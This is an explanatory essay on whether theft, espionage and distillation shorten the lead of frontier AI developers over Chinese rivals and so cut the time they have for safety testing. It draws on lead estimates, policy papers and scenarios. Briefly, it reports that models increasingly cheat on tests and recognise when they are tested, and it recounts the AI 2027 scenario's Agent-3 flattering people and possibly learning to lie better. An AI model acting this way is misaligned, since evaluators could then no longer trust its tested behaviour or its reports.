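# Does theft use up the time a leading AI developer could spend on safety?

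## The argument that theft uses up time for safety

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms follow some distance behind. People who write about AI strategy have worried for years that spies, especially Chinese ones, will steal what the leading companies have built. Most of that worry is about money and military power, but some is about safety, for a less direct reason. A company with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check whether its newest model is dangerous. If theft brings a rival close behind, the company may feel that it can't stop.

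### What there is to steal

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers a question. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines, potentially without any of the developer's safeguards. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights, though intruders had got into other systems at leading companies, including Microsoft's email.

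Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same computing power. A secret might be a better training recipe or a way to get useful practice data from an older model. Taking one doesn't require a huge download, because an employee who changes jobs can simply remember it.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model a great many questions through paid or fraudulent accounts, without having to break in. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls large-scale distillation "systematic industrial espionage". It also asks Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests the law is less settled than that phrase implies. "Theft" below therefore means taking weights and secrets, and distillation is counted separately.

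### Why a finished model needs time

When training ends, the developer only partly knows what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers then try to find out whether the model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards survive people trying to break them. The developer also works on alignment, which means getting the model to pursue the aims its makers intend and checking that it does. If a result is bad, the developer may train the model further and then have to restart some of the tests.

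Outside testers already complain of having too little time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use, and they hit the cap before they can run anything large or thorough in the days before release. A developer could ease part of that shortage by raising the cap, without giving up any of its lead. The other complaint in the article is harder to fix. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them. Good behaviour under test then reveals less about how a model will behave afterwards.

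*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the same problem in more detail. A company named OpenBrain spends months testing a model named Agent-3. On well-defined machine-learning tasks, the team can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and trains the model accordingly. On vaguer questions, Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear. Its rate of fabrication falls during training, but the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Humans need several days to review one day of its work. The story proves nothing about real models, but it shows why people who think about the problem ask for months rather than days.

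### Four premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. A careful developer is ahead of its rivals.
2. Theft shortens that developer's lead.
3. A shorter lead leaves the developer less room for caution.
4. The developer would otherwise have used that room for safety.

Each of these four premises can be false while the other three are true. The leading company may not be the careful one. A thief may steal a model but lack the chips to do much with it. A developer may hurry just as much with a ten-month lead as with a two-month lead. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, even raises the possibility that secure weights make the race more worth winning. And a company with enough time for safety work may spend it on new products instead. The sections below examine the premises in turn.

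Other arguments for guarding AI companies do not depend on theft taking time away from safety. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants government-audited data centres and vetted staff for the riskiest models, chiefly because China might otherwise reach advanced general AI before the United States and gain a monopoly on global power. That argument depends on the lead being valuable, but not on how a company uses the extra months. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank work on AI security by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security.

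### Lead and slack

A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country reaches a capability before another. Slack is the part of a lead that the developer can give up without a rival overtaking it.

Suppose developer A reaches a capability that its nearest rival, B, is on course to reach twelve months later. A doesn't know exactly how much progress B has made, so it wants to keep a lead of at least three months, which leaves nine months of slack. If A stops training for six months to test and repair its model, it will still be six months ahead when it starts again. But if B steals enough before the tests begin to cut the gap to five months, A has only two months of slack, and the same six months of testing would leave it a month behind.

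A could use its lead to slow down instead of stopping completely. Working at half speed for a year would also use up six months of the lead. Moving staff and compute from training to safety research uses up some of the lead too, though the amount is harder to state in months.

A's slack depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which may not be the rival that steals. If a third developer, C, is in the same country as A and four months behind it from the beginning, A's slack is one month, and it stays one month even if B's spies cut seven months off B's distance behind A. Arguments about theft are usually about one country's lead over another, but a company usually decides whether to pause a training run, and its lead over its nearest rival can be very different from its country's lead.

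### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the coming of AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote that a healthy American lead "will be the necessary buffer that gives us margin to get AI safety right". By his rough estimate, a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin, but a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all", because both sides would race through the most dangerous period without daring to slow down.

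Aschenbrenner calls that period the intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He wants the option to "cash in" parts of the lead then, for instance by delaying for six months to get more assurance about safety, or by giving a large share of compute to alignment. This is also when he most fears theft. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the explosion began, it could start its own, however far behind it had been. He expects that the United States would then lose its whole lead, and with it the margin for safety.

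He adds that a developer can lose time even if nobody has stolen anything. If it reaches this point with weak security, it must either continue and risk having the model stolen, or wait until its defences are ready and risk losing the lead.

He does not estimate how many months a theft would remove, and in the case that worries him most, he assumes the whole lead is lost. His account of what a leader does with its lead is mostly an account of what it *should* do. He writes that safety may well require a slowdown at critical moments, but this does not show that a company or a government would choose one.

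Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument's most quoted numbers in a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making sure that what it builds is safe, and still be in front. If it were level with China, he said, it would have to worry about unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination at the same time, and would have no good option.

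Amodei offered the six months as an illustration ("Let's say"). Later in the interview he said that a couple of years was the biggest gap he could imagine, so the example sets aside a quarter of the longest lead he thinks possible. A quarter of an eight-month lead would be two months.

Amodei gave the example while defending export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, not while discussing spies. He argued that a country can stay ahead by speeding up, but that this uses up the time for care, whereas holding the rival back widens the gap without using up that time. He made the same case in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment would give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He expected the delay to last a few years at most and described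 the result as a slight moderation in the pace of development. He regarded substantially slowing the technology as untenable.

The same reasoning applies to theft because it depends only on the length of the lead. Chip controls lengthen the gap by slowing the follower, and theft shortens it by letting the follower skip work that the leader had to do. In either case, the remaining gap is all the time the leader has to spend on safety. Amodei made this connection when Schneider asked what would happen to the gap if Beijing decided to steal weights. He answered that a two-year lead would be a buffer for dealing with safety problems, and that to have it the United States would need to keep state spies away from the most powerful models for about that long. He thought this "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the government and from the models themselves.

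The argument for chip controls applies only imperfectly to theft, though. A follower with enough chips can make model after model, as Amodei pointed out, whereas a stolen file is one model that starts to go out of date on the day of the theft. He also told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be substantially harder, since its makers tuned it to their own machines. Chip controls affect how fast the follower advances, whereas a theft moves it forward once, after which its speed depends on its own chips and people. The exception is a model good enough to speed up research by itself, which is the kind Aschenbrenner fears will be stolen.

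By May 2026 Anthropic had turned its chief executive's example into a policy goal. Its *2028* paper describes two futures. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the abilities of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic writes that acting quickly may make it possible to "lock in" the longer lead. The two channels it wants closed are smuggled or rented chips and distillation, not stolen weights.

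The paper is most relevant to the link between a short lead and less caution. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to feel more pressure to release models without first taking prudent safety measures, and governments to hesitate over rules that might slow those companies. Anthropic presents this as a likely effect and does not measure it. It also competes with the Chinese firms whose access it wants to restrict. The paper is less specific than Amodei was in 2025 about how a long lead would be used. Anthropic describes breathing room for democracies to set rules and norms for AI, which could include months of testing or could mean something else.

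*AI 2027* illustrates the argument with a scenario. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence has long been stealing algorithmic secrets, but its chiefs believe they may get only one chance to steal the weights. They debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one, and decide to wait. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The White House responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent that do little damage, both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the sense of an arms race grows.

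By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. The theft is only part of the reason, because Beijing had also merged its AI companies' research and pooled their chips. DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute, and the gap looks more likely to widen than to close. By then OpenBrain's AI systems make algorithmic progress 25 times faster, so two months at that rate equal about four years of ordinary progress.

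The scene illustrates well how a theft can shorten a lead, but it gives less support to the premise that the leader would have used the time for safety. Before the theft, OpenBrain had a lead of about six months and was already using Agent-2 to build its successor as fast as it could. In a later scenario that reuses the theft, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent is more than six months behind when the theft happens, but OpenBrain's other competitors are only about a month behind. Even before China stole anything, OpenBrain could have slowed down for a month at most without losing its lead.

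## How long the leads are

The gaps in *AI 2027* are fictional, but several groups have tried to measure the real ones by comparing models' test scores. Estimates for the same pair of models can differ by months. Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are much closer to one another, and a company deciding whether to pause has to consider its American rivals too.

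### Counting backward and counting forward

Suppose the leader's newest model scores 100 on some scale and the follower's best model scores 90. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader's own models first scored 90. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach 100. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous Substack writer scaling01 (2026), uses these terms. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, which can be calculated from past scores alone. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast of the follower's chips, staff and methods.

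The two numbers are equal as long as both developers improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader speeds up. Suppose both gain 12 points a year and the follower is 12 points behind, so both methods give a lead of twelve months. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, after a year the leader has gained 24 points and the follower 12. The follower is now where the leader was a year earlier, so the lead measured backward is still twelve months. But the follower is 24 points behind, and at 12 points a year it will take two years to reach the leader's current level.

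If the follower speeds up too, the gap in months shrinks. When both developers gain 24 points a year, a follower 12 points behind is six months behind by either method, although it is no closer in capability than before.

Progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A seven-month gap equaled about three and a half points at the older pace and equals about eight now. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi made the same point about a Chinese model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

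The forward-looking gap matters more to a leader thinking of stopping, because it is the time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the leader is speeding up and the follower can't, the leader may have more time than the published figures suggest.

Turning scores into dates adds more uncertainty, because developers release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely get the same score. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. scaling01 gave it a preliminary index score of 155.5, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind the weaker model and 4.4 months behind the stronger one. Smooth trend lines through all the models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

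scaling01 also projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. The trend for China as a whole pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the launch, while Moonshot's own trend pointed to December 2026, 8.6 months after it. Estimates based on one model in one week therefore ranged from 4.4 to 11 months. These two projections are less certain than the other figures because the Mythos score is itself an estimate, with several points of uncertainty.

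The choice of tests makes at least as much difference. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used combined score, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Of the 35 results Moonshot itself published, 24 were for vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or very long documents. Epoch's index depends less on anyone's choice of weights. It uses a statistical model to estimate a single ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best predict all the scores. A system gets more credit for doing well on a hard test than on an easy one.

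### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar number with its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, covered five subjects from mathematics to cyberattacks, and included unpublished tests of its own. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with models only two months old.

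On one public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because developers tune their models to public tests, and partly because those tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. In either case, a lead estimated from public tests alone will probably be too short.

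By the summer the gap looked smaller, at least in some areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports the results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from first entry to full control, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated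 networks than short tasks. It had previously measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI also warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. A joint test of Kimi K3 later that month supported the warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give the gap in months, but it reports a large difference in performance. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 network steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, the best American models took control of the target program about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

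The gap for open-weight models is not quite the same as the gap for China, since some Chinese firms keep their best models closed and some American firms publish theirs. Epoch AI put the average open-weight gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. But at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch compares the 8 points with the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is how long ago the frontier passed the level of the best open model, while seven months is closer to the time a follower would need to gain 8 points at the frontier's average pace.

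Kimi K3 led some people to conclude that the gap had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Until then, Axios reported, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to a summary in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The cyber results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

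Estimates from October 2026 onward disagree, mostly because they use different units. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in early October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a general test of reasoning and knowledge. The percentage doesn't show how long the lead is, because a 3 per cent gap could represent a few weeks of work on an easy test or a year of work on a hard one.

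By late November the Artificial Analysis index showed a much wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so not all of the 18-point gap reflects new American progress. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as China's access to chips and American models tightens. At about the same time, the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months. A late-2026 ChinaTalk article put the public gap at six to seven months, and estimated that it would be about twice as long if Chinese companies could not copy or learn from American ones.

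None of these estimates comes close to the two years in Amodei's example, and even Epoch's longest gap since 2023 was 14 months. A lead of six and a half months is well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner thought would give a reasonable margin, but longer than the one to two months that he thought would leave no room. If American developers spent a quarter of that lead on safety, as in Amodei's example, they would have about seven weeks.

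### What release dates miss

Nearly all of these figures are based on public release dates, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026, began using it internally in February and delayed launching the preview until April because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. If a Chinese company releases a model as soon as it is ready, comparing release dates makes the American lead look about three months shorter than it is.

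ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, for a total of eight or nine. scaling01 suggests that the longer safety testing at American companies could add about a month. Both corrections are guesses, because nobody outside the companies knows how long each one holds a model before releasing it, and a Chinese company could be holding one back too. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies release quickly, but it's weak evidence about any particular model.

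Counting hidden months as part of the lead also complicates the safety argument, because the months between January and April were already partly time for safety. Anthropic could test Mythos and limit access to it while the next model was under way, so it didn't have to stop anything. Delaying a release in this way shortens the lead much less than pausing training does, and its effect on followers is a separate question.

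The same problem affects comparisons between American companies, where it can change the order. On Epoch's figures for the spring of 2026, Anthropic's best scored model was third, behind OpenAI's and Google's, but Epoch's table had no score for Mythos Preview. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for that model is right, Anthropic was first. A company that wants to know how much slack it has must therefore guess what its rivals are withholding, and the guess can be wrong by more than the gap between the companies.

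### How close the American companies are

The lead changed hands four times between November 2025 and early March 2026, according to the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it back 23 days later. Google regained it on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro and held it for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these leads were too small to be sure of. GPT-5.2 is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the later edition of the table but two points behind in the earlier one.

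The table below gives each leading company's best score in late April 2026. The last column converts each company's gap from the top score into time, using the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. This conversion is a rough calculation and not Epoch's.

| Company | Model | Released | Index score | Behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 10 weeks |
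| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 12 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 16 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 29 weeks |

The other American companies are two to four months behind OpenAI, and the Chinese company is more than six months behind. These gaps are measured days after OpenAI's release, when its lead is greatest, and Google's model is already two months old. The uncertainty is also large. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 155.8 to 167.5, includes the scores of both Google's and Anthropic's models.

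The two or three weeks a company spends at the top don't directly measure its lead. Companies take turns at the top partly because they release models at different times, and the company that has just lost the top place may have a better model nearly finished. But if one company had been far ahead of the others that winter, it would not have lost the top place so quickly.

The leading developers might not stay so close. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score on Epoch's index was rising by 18 points a year, even without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's by 14. After a year, that difference would add about three months to the gap between them. If Mythos counts, Anthropic's rate rises to 25 points and the extra gap to about nine months, as long as the American lead over China. One year's trend line is weak evidence for that, particularly when it depends so heavily on a single estimated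 score. Anthropic led the November standings that Tom's Hardware described, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all still had models between Anthropic's and the best Chinese one.

### The nearest rival

As the case of developers A, B and C showed, the leader's slack depends on its closest rival, which may not be the developer that steals. Theft by a foreign follower therefore reduces the leader's slack only if it saves the follower enough time to overtake the closest rival. Suppose the closest American rival is two months behind the leader and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. Theft that saves the Chinese developer five months or less wouldn't reduce the leader's slack, while theft that saves it six months would reduce the slack by one month. If hidden models stretch the Chinese gap to nine months, theft would have to save more than seven months to reduce the slack.

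This makes the argument about theft weaker than talk of "the American lead" suggests. A country's companies can use its whole lead for safety only if they slow down together. If only one American company stops for four months, its American rivals will probably overtake it well before a Chinese company does. The newsletter Interconnects, writing about GLM-5.3, found it hard to see the race easing soon with so many labs building models close to the frontier.

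Theft becomes decisive in two situations. One is when a common rule or agreement binds all the leading American companies. If none of them can use another's pause to get ahead, the nearest rival that matters is the foreign one. If the companies have a seven-month lead and keep a three-month margin, they have four months between them to use for safety, and a theft that moves the foreign rival forward four months removes all of it. So people who want American companies to slow down together have more reason to worry about spies than a company that might slow down alone.

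The other is a theft large enough to put the thief ahead of all the leader's American rivals. A thief that steals the leader's best model can run it immediately, and that model alone puts it level with the leader. How long it can stay level depends on its chips and people.

One reasonable objection is that a leader may not mind if another American company overtakes it, as long as no Chinese company does. In that case only its lead over Chinese companies matters, and each month that theft takes from that lead is a month less for safety. But if the leader pauses, an American company a few weeks or months behind can overtake it. Whether the pause makes the world safer then depends on how careful that company is, even if the leader's secrets are protected from Beijing.

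The gap with China can also matter through politics, even when it doesn't determine how much time any company can spare. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Politicians who believe this are less likely to pass a rule that slows American companies. If a theft made the gap look even smaller, it could help prevent a rule that would have given all the companies time to spend on safety.

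China also has more than one leading developer. The best Chinese model came from DeepSeek in April 2026, from Z.ai in June and from Moonshot in July. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. Stolen secrets that stay with one Chinese company shorten America's lead only if that company was already near the top in China or the secrets help it get there. If Beijing passes them on to several companies, at least one is more likely to close the gap, and the American leader will not know which one to watch.

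## How much of a lead theft and copying remove

Copying reduces a leader's slack only if it brings the follower closer to the leader than the nearest rival already is. That depends on what the follower obtains. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) describes three ways China works around its shortage of computing power: getting more chips (by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making its own), industrial espionage, and distillation. Spies can steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, which affect the gap differently. Published estimates of the effect in months exist only for distillation.

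### Stolen weights

Stealing the leader's best model closes the whole gap at once. Fist, Khan and colleagues call a model's weights "the crown jewels" compared with what a company can collect by distillation, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They think well-resourced state-backed groups could already steal the weights.

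The thief gets much less help with building the next model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the file shows the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but little else about how the developer made it. The file doesn't contain the training data, the training recipe or the notes on failed experiments. If the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief might get some secrets out by questioning it. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

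After the theft the gap opens again, at a rate that depends on the thief's chips and methods (a later section works through an example). The exception is a model that speeds up AI research, the kind Aschenbrenner fears will be stolen. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using such a model internally before release to do research five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it in its own laboratories and perhaps jump ahead. Fist and colleagues likewise expect foreign states to prioritize stealing a model that can fully automate AI research. The speed-up would probably be smaller for the thief than for OpenAI, though, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and a Chinese thief would have fewer chips for both.

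The time saved also depends on how far behind the thief was. Stealing the leader's best model saves a developer seven months if it was seven months behind, but only two if it had already come within two months by other means. Banerjee makes a similar point about price, arguing that if anyone can download a model only a couple of months behind the frontier, the frontier weights aren't worth much more.

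As of December 2025, no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed, so nobody had a real case to check any of this against. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress still described weight theft as an "ever-present risk", and the major public accusations that American companies and agencies made that year were about distillation.

### The cost of running a stolen model

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that weights might become less worth stealing. He starts from the two ways a developer can spend computing power. The developer pays once for training, which produces the weights. Inference is the computing a trained model needs for each task, and whoever runs the model pays for it every time. OpenAI's first reasoning models gave better answers if they reasoned for longer, which takes more inference. At about the same time,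 unnamed employees at leading companies were telling reporters that larger training runs had brought only modest gains.

By Ord's rule of thumb, increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute fivefold (10 to the power of 0.7). A model that uses 100 times as much inference therefore performs like one trained with about 25 times as much compute. A thief who takes the model file but can't pay for the extra inference gets only the weaker performance.

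He then supposes that training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while inference grows a hundredfold. A thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved. Two years later the same theft would save a sixteenth as much. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than training if it wanted to use the model as widely as leading companies use theirs.

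Ord's argument requires the extra computing power to go into using models rather than training them. He said clearly that it might go into training instead, and much of it has. American developers now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights towards whatever worked. Generating those attempts is inference, but it happens during training and its benefits end up in the weights. The Institute for Progress also reports that leading companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers. A thief in 2026 would save far more than the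 cost of a GPT-4-level training run, so this half of Ord's argument no longer holds.

The other half, that a thief must pay to run what it steals, is better supported. In 2025 several Chinese companies had strong models but too few chips to run them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot admitted its Kimi K2 model was very slow a few days after launch, and that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. In 2026 Chinese companies still had at most a tenth of the computing power available to American ones. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it could not match OpenAI's prices.

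Some uses of a stolen model need far fewer chips than a public chatbot does. Examples are an intelligence service looking for weaknesses in a few important programs, or a company using the model only to train its own. With the weights on its own machines, the company could collect as many outputs as its chips allowed, including the full reasoning that American companies now hide from customers. Automated research is in between, since the benefit grows with the number of copies a thief can run. The cost of inference therefore protects the leader's sales better than it protects its technical lead.

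### Stolen secrets

A thief can use an algorithmic secret in every model it trains afterwards. If a new method gives the same result with half the compute, learning it in effect doubles the chips a follower has for training.

Developers spend most of their research computing on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with about $500 million going on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and other research. A competitor that learned what OpenAI had learned could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. If it learned everything and had to pay only for the final runs, a sixteenth of OpenAI's research budget, or about $310 million, would cover more than 60 per cent of their cost. In practice, no thief learns everything, and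 a follower that knows how to make good synthetic data still has to pay to make it. Epoch's estimate also covers just one company in one year.

Stealing a secret saves a follower only the time it would have taken to learn it anyway. Epoch AI describes how methods spread without theft, as researchers gossip, change jobs and work out from public information what a rival must have done. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into doing it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

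Fist and colleagues think that the compute efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower that learns each new method six months late needs about three times as much compute as the leader for the same result. Stealing the methods as soon as the leader found them would remove that disadvantage. But if the methods would have leaked in two months anyway, the theft would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.5. Nobody outside the companies knows how long their secrets last, so there is no good way to choose between these figures. Leaks through departing employees are the hardest to count, because a company can fail to notice that someone who leaves remembers something valuable.

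### What distillation can copy

Early in training, a model learns by imitating text from the internet or, in distillation, a stronger model's answers. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to imitate, so they depend on reinforcement learning, where a model may need many attempts to find a good solution. A follower can train on the solutions the leader's model found and skip many of those attempts.

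Distillation can improve a weak model a great deal. Hindustan Times reports an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, and the copier also needs chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. Fist and colleagues add that a student much smaller than its teacher gains less, so chip controls also limit what the copier can get from distillation.

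A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, similarly found that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper, smaller systems but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan acknowledged that the campaigns are serious but said they improve models only to a limited extent and don't fully explain Chinese progress.

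Distillation also works only on models that the copier can reach. A Chinese company can send questions to Claude or ChatGPT, but not to a model that Anthropic or OpenAI is still testing. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make overtaking difficult. The Information gave a different reason, which was that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

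Kimi K3's ranking shows that near-parity can be temporary. It was third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its July release, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower that relies on distillation could still overtake the leader in principle, because it can train on an American model's outputs and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk points this out for coding, where a program can check whether the answer works. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, which Chinese companies lack.

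### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most detailed estimate of distillation's effect in months comes from the Institute for Progress, and ChinaTalk describes its method. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese companies, even counting the chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months, or half of that lead.

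A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months implies about 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings. By this rough calculation, distillation lets a Chinese company with a sixteenth of the compute do as well as it would with a quarter of the compute and without distillation.

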